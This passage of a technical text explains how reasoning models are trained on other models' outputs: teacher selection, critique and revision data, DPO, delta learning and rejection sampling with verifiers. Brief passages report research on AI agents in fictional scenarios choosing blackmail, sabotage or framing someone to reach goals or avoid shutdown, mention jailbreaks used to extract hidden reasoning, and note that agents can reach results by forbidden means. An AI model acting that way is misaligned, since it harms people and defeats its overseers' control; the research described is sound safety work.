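Guha and colleagues found that QwQ, which they describe as the weaker model, was a better teacher than R1. Their result has become a standard example of a weaker model teaching better, but it is less striking given how close the two models' scores are. R1 scores 65.3% over 12 benchmarks and QwQ scores 64.2%, and R1's lead comes mainly from science questions and one programming benchmark. QwQ equals or beats R1 on all five mathematics benchmarks, so at least in mathematics, the better teacher was also slightly better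 at solving the problems.

For the final dataset, the team scaled its recipe up to 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 programming and 100,000 science examples, all with answers from QwQ. OpenThinker3-7B, the student trained on them, averaged 55.3% over the 12 benchmarks, compared with 24.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before this training and 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

| Benchmark | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
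|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (held out) | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| HMMT, a harder school contest (held out) | 42.7 | 25.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent programming problems (held out) | 51.7 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions (held out) | 10.2 | 12.4 |

The two students started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the data may not account for the whole difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions from specialists, the new model scored 12.7% before training and slightly less afterward. The recipe also worked outside the Qwen family. Training on 100,000 of the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 43.2% to 83.8%.

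A student can become more accurate than its teacher. In a side experiment, Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, and explain its reasoning. R1 was right 73.9% of the time. They took five of R1's replies for each of 2,000 opinions, kept those that agreed with the majority answer, and trained a seven-billion-parameter student on them. This raised the student's accuracy from 27.1% to 81.9%. On a narrow task like this one, a majority vote can remove many of the teacher's scattered errors from the training data.

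### Why a stronger model can teach worse

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested teachers on a wider scale. They had eleven reasoning models answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models separately on each teacher's answers. The table shows seven of the teachers and four of the students, with average scores in per cent on four mathematics benchmarks.

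| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 33.0 |
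| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 18.2 |

QwQ was a clearly better teacher than R1 for the smaller Qwen students, slightly better for the 14-billion-parameter one, and no better for Llama, so no teacher was best for every student. Yang and colleagues ranked the teachers by various properties and compared each ranking with the students' results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, ranking by number of parameters scored 0.01 on average, and ranking by the teacher's own accuracy scored 0.23.

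The share of correct answers in a teacher's data is not a much better predictor of how well it teaches, scoring 0.33. This fits an earlier finding by Du and colleagues that a student trained on 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers did about as well as one trained on 50 with correct answers. Some property of the reasoning itself must therefore make some teachers better than others, and researchers have proposed several candidates.

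One reason a strong model can be a poor teacher is that its writing is unfamiliar to the student. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, solves these problems well but taught every student poorly. Text from its 20-billion-parameter version was about twice as surprising per token to the Qwen2.5-7B student as text from Qwen3-8B, one of that student's best teachers. Familiarity alone is not enough, though. Text from Nemotron-Super and Magistral-Small was the least surprising to this student, but neither model was among its best teachers, perhaps because their text had less for it to learn. A shared model family doesn't ensure a good match either. Nemotron-Super descends from Llama, yet the Llama student did better with R1 and four Qwen teachers. A score that combines familiarity with novelty predicted results much better, with a correlation of 0.86.

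Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of content and style, because two teachers differ in both. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answers to programming tasks and changes only the reasoning that precedes them. Students learned more from reasoning written in the style of their own model family than from the teacher's original reasoning, and far more than from reasoning in a generic style. The answers also mattered, since a weaker teacher's answers gave worse results. The experiment does not isolate style completely, because the generic traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, so their content was poorer too.

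Compressed reasoning is another candidate, and it has been tested more cleanly. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Both averaged about 59% accuracy, but one had been penalised for long answers during training. Switching to that more concise teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. The method combined distillation with RL, so the effect might differ in plain SFT. When Guha and colleagues removed the self-correction from 12,000 traces, the average length fell from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. Du and colleagues removed only stock phrases, such as "but wait", with almost no loss, so the drop in Guha's experiment probably came from the missing steps.

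Reasoning traces can also be too long for a student, so no single length is best for all students. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with three billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers. They did better on a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers. According to the literature review in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), other researchers have found that even a few long traces can sharply degrade a small student's performance.

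*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes directly testing whether a student can use a trace by giving it the first part of a correct solution and sampling continuations. Suppose a student finishes a problem correctly in six out of ten attempts after seeing half of one teacher's trace, but in only one out of ten after seeing half of another's. Both traces are correct, but the student can follow the first far better.

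*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025), by contrast, reports that students trained on R1's traces did better than those trained on QwQ's. The paper dates from March 2025, when Alibaba replaced a preview of QwQ with the final model, so it may have used a different version of QwQ than Guha and colleagues did.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that strengthening a teacher can also harm a student in pretraining, and names mismatched architectures and overtrained teachers as causes. The evidence favours trying a small sample from several teachers on the intended student before choosing one. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that picking teachers by a score for their fit with the student raised student performance by 7% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH, compared with picking the most accurate teacher.

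### Teachers that hide their reasoning

All this requires access to the teacher's reasoning. According to Lambert, companies with closed reasoning models stopped returning the full trace, and many now return only an answer with a short explanation or summary. Some developers tried to get around this with jailbreaks, which Lambert calls controversial, but more turned to open models, which anyone can run and whose full trace is visible.

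A summary, like the polished human solution to the factorisation of 8,051, gives the result and leaves out the search. Asking the teacher to explain its answer afterwards does not necessarily fix this. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, give the example of the equation √((x − 1)²) = 2. If the teacher first answers x = 3 and is then asked why, it can substitute 3, find that the equation holds and stop. The explanation is correct but misses the second solution, x = −1.

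Yu and colleagues published a different approach in October 2026. They start with a short solution and ask the teacher, in a separate query for each step, to work the step out afresh and correct any mistake. They then join the replies into one long worked solution and use it for ordinary SFT. This solution is a new explanation, and they do not claim that it reproduces the teacher's hidden trace.

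The experiments covered two teachers, two students and four benchmarks in mathematics and programming, for 16 combinations. The stepwise method beat three published alternatives in 14 of them, though by less than one point in ten of those 14. It had a clearer lead over asking for a full explanation in one go. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 70.9% on 500 MATH problems before training, 75.3% after training on explanations written in one go and 79.3% after training on stepwise ones. On the easier GSM8K, the student scored 93.9% after training on explanations written in one go and 94.3% after training on stepwise ones. Explanations of an answer already given did worse than ordinary worked solutions in all 16 combinations.

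The method requires an extra query for every step, and splitting the steps further added little. Yu and colleagues didn't compare their data with the teachers' internal traces, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of a hidden trace's value a team could recover this way. The results do suggest that hiding a model's trace makes learning from the model harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Who may serve as a teacher

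OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a developer who trains a model on those outputs may be breaking a contract. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation.

In September 2026, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale and to the means of access, which they say included resellers that hid users' identities and got around regional bans. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of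 $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day as groundless and without legal basis. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry had said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over the accusation. Chen and Li also wrote that the advisory provided no evidence.

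The two governments agree that the technique itself is ordinary, so the ministry's main argument doesn't rebut the charge about access. The advisory's timeline also has a problem. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the first release of R1 in January. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out too late for the period the agencies give.

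The agencies also advise US companies to alter their replies subtly when they suspect distillation. If companies do this, teams that buy answers from a closed model will have another reason to check them, because a company could wrongly suspect a team and spoil its data without any visible error. The accusation, if true, would also affect people who never used an American model. The first two OpenThoughts datasets relied on R1 for their answers, so listing "DeepSeek-R1" in their producer field would identify only the most recent teacher and omit the earlier ones.

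## Critiques, revisions and preference pairs

A teacher model can also judge answers instead of writing them. Its judgement can become a critique that the student learns to write, a revised answer that the student imitates, or a pair of answers from which the student learns to tell better from worse. This data trains the model that will answer the user, whereas human step labels mostly train a verifier.

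### Learning to write critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions and their unchecked answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer that pointed out errors, suggested improvements or confirmed that the answer was right. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. The student model then trained on the critiques, with the questions and answers as context excluded from the loss. In the tests, it answered new questions directly, without writing critiques.

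For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary SFT on three other sets of 50,000 examples. The table shows average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original WebInstruct answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
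| New answers by GPT-4o | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers is the most informative, because the same teacher wrote both sets. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but length doesn't explain the result, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary SFT answers. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it scored 52.0%, also better than with GPT-4o's answers.

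Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to critiquing itself, but a critique that corrects a mistake also contains some of the teacher's own working. They also compared critiques only with GPT-4o's fairly short answers, and a student might learn much the same from long reasoning traces such as R1's.

The researchers read 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, such as missed errors or complaints about correct steps. Adding 50,000 ordinary solutions from another dataset to the training data lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.1% to 54.8%, and training on the critiques first and then on those solutions lowered it to 51.6%. Skill at critiquing also didn't carry over to self-correction, as models that critiqued and refined their own outputs did worse than models that simply answered.

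### Training on the revision alone

A critique can also be an intermediate step toward a better answer. *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced this approach as the critique-and-revise method. It starts with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. After a second instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The training example pairs the original request with the rewritten reply and omits the intermediate steps.

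The instructions for each revision were drawn at random from a list of 16 principles, the "constitution". Anthropic used about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People wrote about 42,000 of them, and a model wrote the rest. Each prompt went through four rounds of revision. To preserve helpfulness, Anthropic added two ordinary replies to each of about 135,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole collection.

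Crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful-only one, but more harmful than a model trained by RL on human judgements of harm. Each further round of revision raised the replies' harmlessness scores and lowered their helpfulness scores.

Small models' revisions scored better when the models wrote a critique first, but in large models the difference was barely noticeable. The 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first replies. A bad critique does less damage here than in Wang's method, because the student never trains on it.

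A model's revisions are off-policy data even when the same model trains on them. The model wrote each revision after reading its first reply and a critique. In training, it learns to produce the same text from the request alone, where it would have given that text a much lower probability.

### A written policy that leaves no trace in the prompt

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies this change of context to a written safety policy. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model a request together with the part of the policy that covers such requests, and the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A judge model with access to the policy then filters the results. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the trace and the answer. Finally, it trains the model with RL, using the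 same judge to provide rewards.

Suppose that a model cites the right rule in 90% of its traces when the policy is in the prompt, and in 2% when it isn't. Once the policy is deleted from the prompts, the dataset consists largely of traces that the model would rarely have produced without it. SFT makes such traces common, so the model can recall the rule without needing pages of policy in every prompt. Constitutional AI trains only on the final reply, so its training data includes replies shaped by a principle but leaves out the principle itself.

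OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Because o1 also reasoned better than those models and went through RL, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy-guided data.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method on open models, with seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller or non-reasoning models as students. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also harmed students' general performance. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

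SFT on policy-guided traces made safe reasoning more likely, but the students kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful prompt, the students replied safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had failed. A student's probabilities and internal states stayed closest to the original model's on the unsafe replies. Choosing the reply whose internal state was least like the original model's cut the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered general scores, by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a test of knowledge.

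### Examples that explain their reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), Anthropic tested whether explanations help safety training generalise. The experiments used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of the tests.

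The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then sampled new transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for instance to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more often in the second. Training on the best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%.

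In the most efficient dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant advised them, so the AI never faced a dilemma itself. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. Training on three million tokens of this advice brought the rate to about 1%, while reaching the same level with scenarios resembling the test took about 85 million tokens. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%.

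Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their evidence is fairly strong, because the advice data looks very different from the test and also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. But the extra instructions and the rewriting may have improved the replies in other ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of stating reasons. The reasons appeared in the replies as explanations to the reader, because the team had switched off the model's separate reasoning trace.

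A set of good examples usually fits several rules. A model trained on examples of an assistant declining to blackmail an engineer might learn not to coerce people, or it might learn only to be careful when a prompt mentions compromising emails. To address this ambiguity before fine-tuning, Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining, which trains the model after pretraining on varied synthetic documents that discuss its intended principles and the reasons for them. Fine-tuning then relies less on the demonstrations alone to convey the intended rule.

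### The DPO loss

SFT on a revised answer discards the original, although the contrast between the two is informative. A preference pair keeps both. The standard way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt x with a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

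Here π is the model in training and π₀, the reference, is a frozen copy of it from the start of the stage. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable a response has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two logarithms into a number from 0 to 1. The constant β is often around 0.1. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to make the loss small.

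In the earlier example, the question is "What is 17 × 6 − 4?", the better response is "It is 98" and the worse is "It is 34". Suppose the reference model gives "98" a probability of 0.50 after "It is", and "34" a probability of 0.30. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference between their logarithms is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. An update then raises the probability of "98" to 0.60 and lowers that of "34" to 0.15. The log ratios become log 1.2 ≈ 0.182 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.693, so their difference is 0.875. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.0875) ≈ 0.650.

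Both responses begin with "It is", so those words cancel out in the DPO loss. DPO therefore trains the model only on the number, whereas SFT would also train it on the shared phrasing.

However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If "98" fell from 0.50 to 0.40 while "34" fell from 0.30 to 0.10, the ratios would be 0.8 and one third. Their logarithms also differ by 0.875, so the loss would again be 0.650, even though the correct answer had become less likely.

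### Learning from two weak answers

The formula only requires the model to assign a probability to each response, so the pair can come from other models, which makes it off-policy. Zhao and colleagues think that training on such pairs usually reshapes behaviour the model can already produce.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, can teach a model even when the model could write a better response than either. They first tested this by counting bold section headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 times per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of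 headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond the three headings in the preferred answers, so a pair can just as easily exaggerate an unwanted difference.

The same thing happened with general quality. The researchers started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through SFT but not preference training, and used DPO to make it prefer answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen averaged 57.5% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for the student. Training raised the student to 63.4%. The original Tülu 3 preference data, made with much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, raised it to 63.0%. The researchers assumed that the larger Qwen's answer was better instead of using a judge, and this matched GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time.

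A proof for logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows how this can happen. Let s, b and w measure how closely the weights of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher point in the correct direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The first steps of training on pairs help the student when:

(b − w)(1 − s²) > s × e

The term e measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. With s = 0.8, b = 0.3 and w = 0.1, both teachers are much worse than the student, yet training helps as long as e is below 0.09. When a model has very many weights, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so e is close to zero. Language models trained on similar text may share errors, so the result shows how the effect is possible but does not predict its size.

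Geng and colleagues also trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The gains grew with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings harmed the student. Both treated the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as better than those of a smaller model, which had 32 billion parameters in one pairing and 14 billion in the other. During this training the student became less likely to produce either the better or the worse answers, as in the arithmetic example. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student learns to avoid good behaviour.

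### Olmo 3's preference data

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how the Allen Institute for AI used delta learning at full scale in its open model family. The team wanted to improve its seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, already trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, with traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger open model. More SFT on those traces made the model worse on all ten benchmarks tested. The team then used the same traces as the better responses in preference pairs, with the worse responses coming from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Qwen3 32B.

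| Benchmark | Before | More SFT on Qwen3 32B traces | DPO, 32B traces over 0.6B traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

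DPO improved seven of the ten scores but lowered the last three in the table. Ettinger and colleagues think SFT failed because the Qwen3 32B traces were weaker than the data the model had already seen. This is uncertain, since Qwen3 32B averages 83.2% on these benchmarks, far above the student. The traces may instead have been a poor fit for this student, as a strong teacher's text sometimes is. In either case, the traces were useful for their contrast with bad ones, but no longer as examples to imitate.

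A large enough quality gap between chosen and rejected responses also mattered for the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3. The team first had a GPT model choose between responses from an updated set of generators, but the average score was no better than with its previous dataset (55.4% against 55.5%). The new generators were probably all so good that their responses differed little. Adding weaker models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4%. Pairing responses from a large Qwen model with responses from a small one gave 57.6%, and combining the two kinds of data gave 60.4%.

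A gap in model size also creates a gap in length, because large models write longer answers. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the student learned to be wordy. For chat, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics, but the seven-billion-parameter model did better after the RL stage that followed. Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 kept rising with more pairs.

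### Borrowed pairs and fresh ones

Olmo 3's result shows that training on preference pairs written by other models can beat further imitation, but it doesn't show whether those pairs beat ones the student has just written. Many of the borrowed pairs train a seven-billion-parameter student to avoid mistakes that a 0.6-billion-parameter model makes but the student rarely does. A pair of fresh samples from the student, one right and one wrong, targets an error that the student still makes.

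Experiments on earlier models directly support using fresh preference pairs. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo and colleagues sampled two responses from the current model at each training step and had another model pick the better one. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's responses to those of a model trained with DPO on a fixed dataset.

The newer experiments address the question less directly. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which the better answer was its own, written before training, and the worse came from a smaller model. This raised its average score from 63.9% to 64.3%. A separate set of pairs, written entirely by weaker models, raised it to 64.5%. The prompts differed and the gains were small, but using the student's own answers as the better ones brought no obvious advantage.

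The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored highest when it trained on borrowed pairs and then on its own samples. In single runs, it averaged 70.1% after SFT alone, 72.7% after SFT and DPO on borrowed pairs, 71.9% after SFT and 1,000 steps of RL on its own samples, and 74.1% after SFT, DPO and then RL. RL also more than made up for the loss in instruction following, raising IFEval from 75.9% after DPO to 82.3%. Because RL used rewards instead of pairs, the comparison changes the training method as well as the source of the data.

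Off-policy preference pairs require less computation than fresh samples from the student, especially for long reasoning. A team can generate the pairs once and reuse them for several students, whereas on-policy training needs new samples from each student throughout. In the RL stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where samples averaged more than 10,000 tokens, generating them took about five times as much computing capacity as training on them.

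## Keeping only outputs that pass a check

Preference training uses a model's bad answers as examples of what to avoid. A team can also throw the bad answers away and fine-tune on the good ones, as long as it has some way to tell them apart. This is rejection sampling, and whatever does the judging automatically, from a string comparison to another language model, is the verifier. The procedure has six steps:

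1. Collect problems that come with something to check against, such as a stored answer or a set of tests.
2. Sample k outputs for each problem from a generator, which can be the student itself or a teacher.
3. Run the verifier on every output and discard the failures.
4. Remove near-duplicates and, where one problem has many outputs left, keep only a few.
5. Fine-tune the student on what remains, using the ordinary SFT loss.
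6. If the student was the generator, return to step 2 with the updated student.

Data that a student generates for itself in this way is still off-policy, because the filter changes how often each output appears. Let p be the share of the student's outputs on a problem that pass. Once the failures are gone, a passing output y makes up this share of the rest:

q(y | x) = π(y | x) / p

If a student's outputs pass the check with probability p, keeping only those that pass makes each one 1/p times as common in the data as in the student's own samples. That is 10 times as common when p = 0.1, but only 1.1 times when p = 0.9. The KL divergence KL(q ‖ π) between the filtered distribution q and the student's distribution π is log(1/p), which is about 2.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so a student has little to learn from its own solutions to problems it nearly always solves.

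### From STaR to ReST

Zelikman and colleagues applied this loop to reasoning in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022). They showed a model a few worked examples, had it reason through many problems, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They fine-tuned the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the process. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. The method requires a model that already performs above chance, and it failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic.

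Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which dates from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), does not use the hints. It samples many outputs for each problem to collect different correct routes to the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, some solutions reach the answer 10 in two calculations and others in one. The term now also covers sampling from a teacher model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines it that way, gives GPT-4 as an example of a teacher, and notes that the filter requires the true answers.

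Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, filters outputs by score instead of checking them against a stored answer. In the Grow step, the model generates a large dataset. In the Improve step, a reward model, typically trained on human feedback, scores the outputs, and the model trains on the best of them. Several Improve steps can reuse the data from one Grow step, which reduces the amount of sampling needed. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), a review, reports that ReST significantly improved machine translation.

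*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST and derived it from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method. Here, the method alternates between sampling outputs from the current model, weighted by reward, and fitting the model to those weighted outputs. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, this amounts to discarding the outputs that score 0 and running SFT on the rest. *ReST-RL* (2025) keeps only the opening parts of filtered outputs and has the model write new continuations during RL, so the model is never trained to imitate the stored text.

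### Yield and precision

If each output is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k outputs is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample independently has probability p = 0.1 of being correct, k = 16 samples have about an 81% chance of including at least one correct output. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 samples. With p = 0.01, 16 samples have only about a 15% chance of including a correct output.

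Real verifiers also make mistakes. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that pass, and f the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that pass. The precision, or the share of kept outputs that are correct, is:

t p / (t p + f (1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If 60% of the outputs it checks are correct, about 97% of those it keeps are correct. That share falls to about 68% when only 10% of the outputs it checks are correct, and to 16% when only 1% are, because there are many more wrong outputs it could accept by mistake.

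Sampling more outputs doesn't raise the precision. Even if the generator can never solve a problem, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one output that this verifier passes. Rejecting more wrong outputs helps much more than accepting more correct ones. At p = 0.1, cutting the false positive rate f from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the precision from 68% to 91%, while raising the true positive rate t from 0.95 to 1 raises it only to 69%.

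### What a pass certifies

Answer matching compares the final answer with a stored one. Li and colleagues note that rule-based matchers can reject equivalent answers, such as "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". This discards good outputs but doesn't add bad ones to the data. A more serious error is passing bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. *STaR* had this problem on tasks with few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 60% right, and two thirds of those correct answers are guesses, even though the matcher classifies every answer correctly.

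Lucky matches are rarer when the answer is complicated, because a grid with hundreds of cells is harder to guess than a small whole number. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, attempt puzzles with known solutions, and kept a trace only if every cell of the final grid was right. They also discarded traces in which the model gave up, repeated itself or ran out of tokens. A language model then read 1,144 of the remaining traces and rejected 16, or 1.4%, mostly for contradictions or for drifting off the task.

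The same weakness affects RL with an answer check. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer, or that the answer depends on it. Fine-tuning on a small number of traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the loss on the reasoning but not the final answer, improved both properties on tasks where they had been poor.

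Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so passing them shows only that the program works on those inputs. If a function searches for the largest number in a list by starting its running maximum at 0, it passes every test in which the largest number is positive but fails on a list of negative numbers. Compilation is a much weaker check, since a program with the wrong algorithm can still compile.

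Proof checkers such as Lean verify every logical step, so they almost never pass an invalid proof. But they can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If the problem requires a positive integer and the formal version allows zero, a proof that zero works will pass.

Judging models can assess open-ended answers, but Li and colleagues warn that superficial cues can affect their verdicts. The judges' errors are also less random than assumed in the formula above. A judge biased toward confident conclusions will repeatedly pass confident wrong answers, and the student can learn to produce them. For software agents, checking the result is not enough, because an agent can reach a correct result by forbidden means.

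A correctness check doesn't measure how well a trace suits the student. Nguyen and Trinh's final dataset contained only traces with correct grids, but about a quarter came from other models. The student trained on it scored 29.03 on the benchmark's hidden puzzles, compared with 44.03 for one trained only on Qwen's own traces. Nguyen and Trinh did not test why, but they suggest that the other models' reasoning style may have been a poor fit, or that the student took longer to finish thinking and hit its token limit more often.

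### The tilt towards easy problems

The check keeps more outputs for problems that the generator solves more often. Suppose a team has 100 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, samples 16 outputs for each problem, and uses the verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The table gives the expected results.

| Chance that one output is correct | Outputs kept, no cap | Outputs kept, at most one per problem | Correct among those kept |
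|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,376 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 224 | 91 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 94 | 62 | 16% |

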